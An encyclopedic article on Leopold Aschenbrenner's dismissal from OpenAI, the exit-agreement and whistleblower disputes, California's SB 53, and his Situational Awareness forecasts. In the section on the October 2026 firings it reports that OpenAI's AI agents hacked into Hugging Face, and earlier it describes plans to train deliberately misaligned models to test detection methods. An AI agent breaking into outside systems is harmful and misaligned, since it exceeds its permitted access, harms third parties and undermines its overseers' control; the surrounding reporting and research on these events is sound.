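# Leopold Aschenbrenner: dismissal from OpenAI, the Situational Awareness essays and the investment fund

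## The superalignment team and the dismissal of April 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a German AI researcher and investor. In 2023 and 2024 he worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on a team that looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 and told staff he had leaked information. He says a major reason was a memo he had sent to board members about how easily foreign actors could steal the company's technology. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays on AI and national security, and started an investment fund of the same name. The fund managed about $45 billion at its peak in July 2026 and lost most of it that month.

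### OpenAI's promise and its board crisis

OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a team to prepare for superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems follow human intent), led the team, which set itself a four-year deadline.

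Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and the developers train it towards the answers they prefer. But people can't usefully rate output they don't understand. In Dwarkesh Patel's June 2024 podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Aschenbrenner gave the example of a model that produces a million lines of complex code. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to work out how to align its successors. They also planned to test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected them.

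OpenAI promised this effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years. The team never got close to that, according to half a dozen sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). One source said nobody had ever defined the figure, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a percent or two for three years and the bulk at the end. Executives also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. In December 2023, the team published a paper, co-written by Aschenbrenner, on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman model.

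Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another source said the team had faced it from the start. Sutskever sat on that board, voted for the dismissal and told Altman the news. He had also sent the independent directors a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", wording he confirmed under oath in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Staff revolted and circulated a letter demanding Altman's return. The New Yorker investigation that Readwise excerpts describes employees pleading with colleagues who hesitated to sign it. Altman was back within days. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part, left the board, and never returned to work at the company.

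Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner's dismissal. OpenAI then disbanded the rest of the superalignment team, about 25 people.

### From economics to OpenAI

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19 with majors in mathematics, statistics and economics. At 17 he wrote a paper on economic growth and existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction). The economist Tyler Cowen gave him a grant, called him an economics prodigy and advised him not to go to graduate school. He also helped found Columbia's chapter of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. That network eventually led him to the FTX Future Fund, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025).

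Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded a foundation called the Future Fund. Aschenbrenner joined its tiny staff in early 2022, and they expected to give away billions of dollars. In November of that year, FTX collapsed and Bankman-Fried's fraud came out. Goldman found no evidence that anyone at the Future Fund had known the money was stolen. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he and Bankman-Fried did not get along by the end, because he had objected to some biosecurity grants as poor value. He concluded that he should pay more attention to the character of successful chief executives, including "people you work for".

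Aschenbrenner next turned to alignment, arguing in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that the field had perhaps 300 researchers, compared with 100,000 in machine learning overall, and needed an effort on the scale of the moon landing. In a companion essay, *Want to win the AGI race?*, he worried that China might get AGI first and gain a decisive advantage. His preoccupation with China therefore predated his time at OpenAI and any quarrel with its management.

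### The dismissal as Aschenbrenner tells it

Nearly everything public about the inside of the case comes from the interview with Patel, who introduces him as a friend.

Aschenbrenner says that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo on OpenAI's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models with the same computing power. He shared the memo with a few colleagues and a couple of people in the leadership, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, there was what he describes as a major security incident, and he then sent the memo to a couple of board members.

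Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy with him. The board had apparently been pressing them about security. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says the HR person told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. He concedes that he could have been more diplomatic about it.

Then, in the spring of 2024, someone pulled him aside to talk with a lawyer, and the conversation "quickly turned adversarial". The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and AGI, how much security AGI would need, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the board crisis. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return. By his account, he thought the directors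 had lost so much trust that they should probably resign, but he objected that the letter did not call for an independent board.

OpenAI talked to a couple of Aschenbrenner's colleagues, then told him he was fired. By then it had gone through all his digital files, which he says is how it found the leak. By his account, the inquiry began before OpenAI knew about the leak. He doesn't say what prompted it.

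Aschenbrenner says the leak was a brainstorming document on the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the path to AGI. He spent a day on it a couple of months after the July 2023 announcement and shared it from his work account with three outside researchers for feedback. He says people at OpenAI did this all the time. He removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending it. The document still contained a link to internal slides, but the link did not work for anyone outside the company.

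When he pressed OpenAI to name the confidential part, he says, it pointed to a line that gave 2027-2028 as the planning date for AGI and also mentioned not setting preparedness timelines. He replies that the superalignment team had already published a four-year horizon. His point is fair about the dates, since four years from July 2023 ends in mid-2027, but weaker about the substance. OpenAI had published a deadline for solving a research problem, and had admitted that it was very unsure how fast AI would develop. A date by which the company actually expected to need plans for AGI would be different information. And if the second half of the line meant that OpenAI had set no timelines for being ready, the July announcement had not disclosed that. It is hard to say more without the document.

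Aschenbrenner lists two lesser charges. OpenAI said he had been unforthcoming, because at first he could not remember whom he had shared the document with. He says the document was more than six months old by then and he had simply forgotten. OpenAI also objected to his discussing policy with outsiders. He had told someone at a think tank, for example, that he thought AGI would become a government project. As evidence, OpenAI cited a private message he had written to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier.

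The Information broke the news in April 2024 in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. The other researcher was Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The reporters did not know what either man was supposed to have leaked. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, The Information also reported that an internal investigation had preceded the firings. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* suggested that the leak might have concerned Q*, an OpenAI reasoning project that had reached the press, and Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, wrote of a leak to journalists. Neither guess fits the document that Aschenbrenner describes.

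### Two accounts

OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment in June 2024 for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. Her statement appears in The Star's reprint, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

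| Point | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI in public | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for dismissal | OpenAI told staff it was a leak; the leak was the brainstorming document | No description of the leak | The Information reported the allegation, content unknown |
| Confidential content | Redacted before sharing; the planning horizon was already public | No answer | The July 2023 announcement, in part |
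| Role of the security memo | The earlier warning turned a reprimand into a dismissal | His concerns "did not lead to his separation" | None |
| HR warning and the remark about racism | Both happened | No answer | None |
| Questions about loyalty | A lawyer asked them | No answer | Silicon UK mentions an investigation, not its questions |
| Lesser charges | OpenAI raised them; he disputes both | No answer | None |
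| Quality of security | Egregiously insufficient | Investment began "years before ChatGPT" | The Star confirms a breach in early 2023 |

The accounts directly conflict only over the memo's role, and that conflict is narrower than the headlines suggested. Aschenbrenner does not deny that OpenAI gave the leak as its reason for firing him. He says someone at OpenAI told him that he was fired, when he might only have been warned, because he had already received a warning over the memo. If that conversation took place, Bourgeois's sentence is misleading at best. One could defend it by separating the concerns he raised from how he raised them, so that he lost his job for a second breach of discipline and not for his opinions about security. But on his account, the first breach was telling the board about security, and the board's job was to oversee the company.

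Two points count against the theory that OpenAI wanted to get rid of a critic and looked for a pretext. It dismissed Izmailov on the same kind of allegation, and nobody has connected him with the memo. Aschenbrenner also says that he had been promoted only a few months earlier, with praise from Sutskever. If the HR warning dates from 2023, as his account suggests, OpenAI may well have promoted him after giving it. The loyalty questions support the theory, because a company concerned only about a document would hardly need to ask what an employee had done during the board crisis. However, Aschenbrenner is the only source for those questions and for the remark about racism.

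Other people who were in a position to know have backed up parts of his account. Kahn's sources confirm what he says about the computing promise, and the New Yorker's reporting matches his memory of pressure to sign the letter. This makes him a more credible witness in general, but it isn't evidence about what was said in a private conversation with HR.

Aschenbrenner refused an exit agreement that offered him close to $1 million in equity to keep quiet. He also told Patel that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him, and that parting ways openly over their disagreements would have been reasonable.

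### The problem of dates

The Times report raises a difficulty that neither side has cleared up. It says that early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023, but did not inform the FBI or the public. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The Times says Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board "after the breach", and it takes this breach to be the incident he alluded to on the podcast. Morris, retelling the story a day later, wrote that the breach had led to the memo, whereas the Times had said only that the memo came after it.

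Aschenbrenner says he wrote the memo first, that the incident happened a few weeks later, and that he approached the board after that. Whether this incident can be the breach the Times reported depends on when he joined OpenAI, which has to be pieced together. On 29 March 2023 he was still writing as an outsider in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, where he put the company's scalable alignment team at about seven people and said that, "from my understanding", it would love to hire more. By 5 July OpenAI was listing him as a contributor to the superalignment announcement. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, puts his time there at roughly a year. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he left right before his "cliff", the date, usually one year in, when an employee's first shares vest. This evidence suggests that he started in the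 spring of 2023, probably no earlier than April.

In that case he could hardly have written the memo before the breach, which happened early in the year. It also seems unlikely that he meant the staff meeting in April, when employees learned of the hack. He would have had to join around the first of that month and write and circulate a critique of the company's security almost at once for the memo to precede the meeting by a few weeks.

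A second, later incident that OpenAI has never disclosed would fit his order of events much better. The Times' sequence would then be literally true, since the memo did reach the board after the breach, and its only error would be treating the two incidents as one. The interview transcript slightly supports this reading. According to a footnote at that point, an item once linked there "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to", but the footnote does not identify the item or the real incident. Alternatively, he may misremember the order, or may have had contact with OpenAI before his name appeared in public.

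The answer bears on what sort of warning the memo was, though it would not settle why OpenAI dismissed him. By his account, he pointed out a weakness before the incident that supported his warning, whereas according to the Times he was reacting to a breach that the whole staff already knew about.

### Later evidence

Goldman's 2025 profile, the fullest outside view of him at OpenAI, draws on conversations with more than a dozen friends, former colleagues and others. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him there, praised his instinct to act. When Aaronson's proposal to watermark ChatGPT's output was languishing, Aschenbrenner took it on himself to push it. A current OpenAI researcher recalled him as alarmingly willing to "piss off the higher-ups", and a former employee found him "a bit abrasive". These two recollections match his own admission that he ruffled feathers,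 and they would be consistent with either account of the dismissal.

Some of the researchers also said that at a holiday party he told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Two people told Goldman they had overheard it. Through representatives, Aschenbrenner and Wang both denied that the exchange took place. If the account is true, OpenAI's worry about his discretion is easier to understand, but Goldman reports that the incident was unrelated to the firing.

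A lawsuit seemed more likely to produce documents. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued the company and its leaders in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including partial depositions of Sutskever, Altman and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, according to TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026). If Aschenbrenner approached the board before November 2023, Toner and McCauley were then directors and might know what happened to the memo. The testimony reported in the press was about Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that former directors said they had removed him over his honesty and candour. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley described growing doubts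 about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight. This testimony is only background to the leadership's annoyance at a memo to directors. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU reported in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

No testimony or exhibits about Aschenbrenner's dismissal have emerged from the case, but the record is large and some may still turn up. The security memo, the HR warning, the brainstorming document and whatever OpenAI gave him in writing when it dismissed him could settle whether the memo played a part. Until some of these become public, the dispute rests on his account and a one-sentence denial.

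## Dissent inside AI companies after the dismissal

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever left politely, but Leike wrote on X that safety had taken second place to products at OpenAI, and by the end of the month he had joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. In the same week as the resignations, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise not to criticise it, which was one reason they so rarely did.

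### Exit agreements and the refused equity

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes theirs) over several years. Departing employees received an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also prohibited them from mentioning the clause, and those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused anyway. According to his statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's June 2024 blog post *OpenAI #8*, the paperwork and his correspondence with the company made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days, but he and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more.

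After the terms became public, OpenAI backed down and wrote to former employees, but it conceded more to some than to others. It told William Saunders that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which, as Mowshowitz points out, is weaker than cancelling it. It released Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, from the clause. He hesitated to say so because he had also promised to keep the clause secret, and he had to ask HR for permission. Piper eventually became confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the terms widely, except where the company and the employee had promised not to disparage each other, as in Sutskever's case. Altman apologised, and Kokotajlo got his equity back.

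OpenAI still controlled when its staff could sell their shares. CNBC reported at the time that in at least two share sales, the company had capped sales at $2 million for former employees and $10 million for current employees. A former employee who wanted to stay on good terms with OpenAI therefore had a reason to keep quiet, even without a clause requiring it.

Kokotajlo stood to lose pay he had already earned, but Aschenbrenner had not reached his vesting date, so the equity he refused was not yet his. He turned down a payment for silence that resembles an ordinary severance deal. He drew this distinction himself when Patel asked, calling it "pretty rough" to put such conditions on vested equity and adding that a severance agreement might be different. Signing would have had much the same effect on the public in either case. Patel suggested that somebody who had signed could not have given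 that interview, and Aschenbrenner replied, "Quite possibly not."

Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner just before the vesting date to gain this leverage. The timing is suggestive, but an employer that has already decided to dismiss someone can save money by doing it before shares vest. Aschenbrenner could afford to refuse more easily than most people because he was about to start an investment firm with wealthy backers.

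### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, the day the Patel interview appeared, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, as did two who had left. The remaining two signatories, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. Aschenbrenner is not among the named signatories.

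They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal act. An engineer who finds her employer dumping chemicals in a river can report an offence, but in 2024 one who found model weights badly guarded might have had no offence to report. A broad confidentiality agreement would also stop her from telling anyone outside the company.

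The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
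4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last of these drew the most criticism. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that it would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", that leaks from AI companies could be dangerous in themselves, and that product teams would stop inviting safety people to sensitive meetings. He wrote that companies had until then let staff voice their worries about AI in public as much as they liked, provided they kept confidences. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had included her in launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Achiam, however, was mainly worried about disclosures outside the company rather than the internal objections Askell described.

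Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave what seems to me the better defence of the letter. He argued that AI companies ask the public to rely on voluntary promises, but an employee who sees the company break one can tell only the company. Mowshowitz supported the first three commitments and thought the fourth would do more harm than good. He wrote that in an extreme case people should break the rule and accept the consequences, though he thought it reasonable to ask that companies at least not sue them. Breaking the rule in such a case may be ethical, but relying on it makes the public's protection depend on employees who are willing to lose their jobs, and four OpenAI employees were unwilling even to sign the letter by name.

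The security memo fits the letter's third commitment almost exactly, since Aschenbrenner took a concern about risk to the board. The brainstorming document fits much less well, because he sent it out for comments and was not raising an alarm after other routes had failed.

### Going to the board, and going outside

Patel summarized the company's case about the memo as Aschenbrenner "going outside the regular chain of command". This objection has some merit, because managers are responsible for the security budget and can't plan sensibly if any researcher can turn directors against them with a paper they have had no chance to rebut. But Aschenbrenner says that he went to the leadership first, and that managers kept calling security their first priority but would not pay for basic measures.

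Patel found it odd that HR would treat the board as an adversary, since the board's job was to make sure OpenAI followed its mission. Directors can't do that job if they hear only from the chief executive. OpenAI could reasonably have asked staff to tell their managers before writing to a director, but a formal warning for writing at all goes well beyond that. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, his argument is much stronger than OpenAI's.

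Aschenbrenner's defense is weaker on the brainstorming document. Confidentiality does little good if each employee decides what counts as confidential, and sending a planning document outside the company fits awkwardly with his view that OpenAI was careless with its secrets. He can reply that his memo was about the theft of weights and algorithmic secrets, which nobody says the document contained. This answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well, but strict security works by taking such decisions away from individuals, even careful ones. If OpenAI had been run the way he wanted, it would probably have been less tolerant of his sharing the document.

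His other defence is that such sharing was common. He says the few dozen former colleagues he has talked to thought the firing "insane". Mowshowitz overstates this, reporting that several dozen colleagues confirmed the practice was normal. If it was, OpenAI enforced a rule against him that it let others ignore. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, says one informal way a company can keep researchers quiet is to be "stricter about enforcing confidentiality policies with you".

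Mowshowitz concludes that, if Aschenbrenner's story is true and complete, OpenAI searched his files for a pretext and fired him "for whistleblowing under false pretenses". He gave weight to the fact that OpenAI had not denied the story, but OpenAI denied it a month later. The search turned up very little to justify a dismissal, but an honest leak inquiry would also have gone through his files, so the search alone doesn't tell us much about the motive.

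Aschenbrenner concedes that OpenAI had no duty to keep him, so his remaining complaint is about the reason for the firing and how OpenAI presented it. This narrower complaint still matters because colleagues learn something different when someone is fired for telling the board about a weakness than when he is fired over a disagreement. The reason also matters legally. Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a cause, so a court would ask only whether OpenAI's reason was illegal.

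### The law up to December 2026

California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, but it protects only reports of lawbreaking. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, partly filled the gap that the Right to Warn signatories had described. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and protects some of their employees when they report a catastrophic danger, even if no law has been broken. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass the reports to their directors every quarter.

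The protection has large gaps. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short of the law's threshold, while New York protects reports of serious harm to a single person. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect going public, even when danger is imminent, and the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. The bill once covered contractors, who do much of the industry's safety testing, but later amendments removed them, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

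The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect people who report security lapses that could let a foreign entity steal advanced AI. Aschenbrenner raised very nearly this concern in his security memo. A 2019 EU directive on whistleblowers covers breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the EU's AI Office runs an online channel for reporting them. The directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which LawAI thinks would matter in the San Francisco area, where spouses often both work in AI, but it is doubtful that the directive could save a job in California.

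OpenAI also has its own policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline and a promise not to retaliate. The policy is useful if managers intend to follow it, but employees who doubt their managers' intentions need a law that a court will enforce.

### SB 53 applied to the two documents

SB 53 did not exist when OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. Suppose that it had, and that OpenAI had been large enough to fall under it.

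Aschenbrenner would first have to be a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a theft of model weights that causes harm. A researcher looking for ways to control future AI would probably qualify, since LawAI expects the term to cover most staff whose work relates to safety. A narrow reading might cover only staff who handle such risks directly, and Aschenbrenner did not work in security.

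The danger described in the memo fits the law's definition less easily. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Theft by a foreign government is not on the list, and a warning that China might catch up with the United States would not count, however serious. Aschenbrenner would have had to argue that poor storage would lead to theft, and that the theft would lead to, for example, a biological attack.

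Reporting a violation of SB 53 is an easier route to protection, because the 50-death threshold does not apply. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights. If OpenAI's framework had promised protections that the company did not have, a memo pointing this out would have reported a violation. The requirement mentions weights but not algorithmic secrets, so about half of Aschenbrenner's worry would fall outside it. He would also have had no violation to report if OpenAI had followed a weak framework.

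Protection also depends on whom he told. The law covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't mention directors. The board has authority over everyone at the company, so the natural reading includes it, but OpenAI could argue that a couple of individual directors have no authority over anyone unless the whole board acts. The anonymous channel would have been safer and would have reached the directors within about three months.

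If the memo passed these tests, the HR warning itself could count as retaliation. To challenge the dismissal, Aschenbrenner would have to show that the memo was probably a contributing factor. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for independent reasons. Aschenbrenner says he was told that "this is a firing and not a warning" because of the memo. If a court believed him, that statement would be strong evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal, and it would seriously weaken OpenAI's defence. If he won, he could get damages, his lawyer's fees and a court order, which would matter far more to both sides than the fine.

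The law does not protect sharing the brainstorming document with the three outside researchers, because they are not on its list of people who can receive protected reports. The document also seems to have contained proposals rather than a report of a danger or a violation. OpenAI could therefore have disciplined Aschenbrenner for sharing it. But if OpenAI would only have warned him over the document, and dismissed him instead because of the memo, the dismissal could still be unlawful.

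### The firings of October 2026

OpenAI faced a similar dispute two and a half years later. In the summer of 2026, its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. Around 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

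All three published accounts of their firing. Korbak wrote that he was told, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing any intellectual property. Wang was accused of opening an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work and that the IT department never acted on her request to remove it.

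OpenAI said that all three had repeatedly broken clear rules on sensitive information, but it gave no details. It told Forlini of a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR. NPR paraphrased the company as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of it. OpenAI also said that it agreed with the recommendations in the three employees' joint letter, including continued access for outside auditors. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns.

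As with Aschenbrenner, outsiders can't judge the alleged breach because they don't know what it was. The law probably wouldn't help the three much. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one, though he kept an open mind on whether the firings were right. But Korbak has a stronger case than Aschenbrenner for going outside the company, because OpenAI had invited METR in and given him the job of dealing with it. An arrangement like that needs written rules about what the contact may share. If OpenAI had such rules, it could say which one Korbak broke without revealing the information.

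### Staying or leaving

| Person | What he did | What it cost him | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Sent the memo to directors; refused the exit agreement; spoke publicly | His job and close to $1 million in unvested equity | He says the board pressed managers on security; no lasting result is public |
| Leike | Resigned, criticised OpenAI publicly and joined Anthropic | His post; any financial loss is unknown | OpenAI dissolved the team and did not keep the computing promise |
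| Kokotajlo | Resigned and refused to sign; joined the Right to Warn letter | His vested equity, until OpenAI restored it | OpenAI withdrew the exit terms for most former staff |
| Korbak | Dealt with METR for OpenAI; published a joint letter after his dismissal | His job | OpenAI restated its commitment to outside evaluators |

Kokotajlo's approach produced the only clear change, but that doesn't establish that resigning works better than staying, because his case had other advantages. Vox had documents, so OpenAI could not dispute the terms. The demand was specific and easy to meet, and the clause threatened the savings of everyone who worked there, including people with no interest in AI risk. Leike wanted more computing power for safety and Aschenbrenner wanted expensive security, and a company racing its competitors will resist both requests no matter who makes them. Kokotajlo told the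 New York Times that he had also tried persuasion from inside, urging Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed.

The cases are also a skewed sample. We hear about people who fell out with their employer, and rarely about someone who persuaded a manager to delay a launch and went back to work. All four people also worked at OpenAI. Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name while employed at Google DeepMind, and said he had nothing specific to warn about at his current or former employer. His example suggests that a general appeal could be fairly safe at another company, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if he had brought his directors a specific complaint.

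## The Situational Awareness essays and their national-security argument

After failing to get OpenAI to spend what he wanted on security, Aschenbrenner took the argument to the public in June 2024 with *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, a 165-page series of essays published in the same week as the Patel interview. He argued that by 2027 AI could probably do the job of an AI researcher, and that automated researchers would then produce superintelligence within a year or so. Whoever built it first would have a decisive military advantage. He thought the United States was ahead, but that its AI companies guarded their work so badly that China could steal it. He therefore expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, in a programme he called The Project.

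### Counting the orders of magnitude

The forecast in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* is based on "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A new method that gets the same result from a tenth of the computing power raises effective compute tenfold. Aschenbrenner counts in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or tenfold changes, so half an OOM is about 3.2-fold.

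He put the growth in computing power at half an OOM a year and the growth from algorithms at another half. Over the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, that comes to

(0.5 + 0.5) × 4 = 4 OOMs, or 10⁴ = 10,000-fold.

His own best guess was higher, at about five OOMs, or 100,000-fold.

| Gain by the end of 2027 | Low | Four years of trend | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
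| Algorithms | 1 OOM | 2 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
| Total | 3 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 6 OOMs |

Aschenbrenner wanted to show that the next four years would bring a jump as big as the one from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-schooler. He estimated that jump at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs), so four would fall short, while five would fall within that range. He could get to five with a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he called only plausible, or with algorithms that improve faster than the trend. He could also count from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, which gives both trends more than five years to run.

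He adds "unhobbling", his word for removing the limits that stop a trained model from using abilities it already has. A model does badly on a hard maths problem if it has to answer immediately, and much better if it can write out the steps. Tools also help, as does software that gets one model to plan and another to criticise. On METR's tests of long tasks, the success rate rose from 5% with the bare GPT-4 to nearly 40% when the same model had better training, tools and surrounding software.

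The kind of unhobbling he cared about most was thinking time. In 2024 a model could think coherently for a few hundred tokens (word fragments), which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be like months of work, a gain of four OOMs. In the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking could replace one OOM of training. If language models behaved similarly, four OOMs of thinking could replace about three of training. He admitted that he could not properly convert unhobbling into effective compute, so he left it out of the 10,000-fold figure.

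Aschenbrenner used the size of past jumps to guess how much effective compute it takes to make an AI researcher, which this arithmetic does not show. Lawfare's 2024 article on the obstacles to AGI by 2027 is most persuasive on this point. Aschenbrenner himself had conceded one large obstacle, which was that developers were running out of internet text and that repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He saw "a very real chance things stall out", but he argued that companies would find ways for models to learn from their own practice, as the Go program AlphaGo had done by playing against itself.

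This prediction soon proved correct. In September 2024, OpenAI released a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method, which had raised one model's score on a hard maths competition from 15.6% to 71.0% without any more of the initial training on text.

### From AGI to a military lead

*II. From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that once a model could do AI research, companies would run the equivalent of 100 million researchers on the chips they would own by 2027. Aschenbrenner did not expect progress to go a million times faster, because experiments need computing power and the automated researchers would have no more of it than the human ones. His argument required a tenfold speed-up, enough to fit a decade of algorithmic progress (five orders of magnitude) into a year.

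He called a tenfold speed-up conservative. Some of his evidence was informal, such as colleagues' agreement that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could save three to ten times the computing power on most projects. He also argued that automated researchers would have better intuitions, having studied every earlier result, and could learn a lot from small experiments. These arguments are reasonable, but they could not be tested because no automated researcher existed yet. He would move his forecast of the speed-up to 2028 if the last part of the job proved hard to automate.

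The military part of the argument relies on a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had weapons perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would have the same effect, because billions of automated scientists would get through decades of military research in that time. Aschenbrenner thought the leader could even destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch, by tracking submarines, sending in swarms of tiny drones and building thousands of missile interceptors.

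Aschenbrenner argued that China could catch up in two ways. It could outbuild the United States, because it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and its best domestic AI chips were only two to three times worse in performance per dollar. It could also steal the algorithms, or wait and steal the weights of the first automated researcher.
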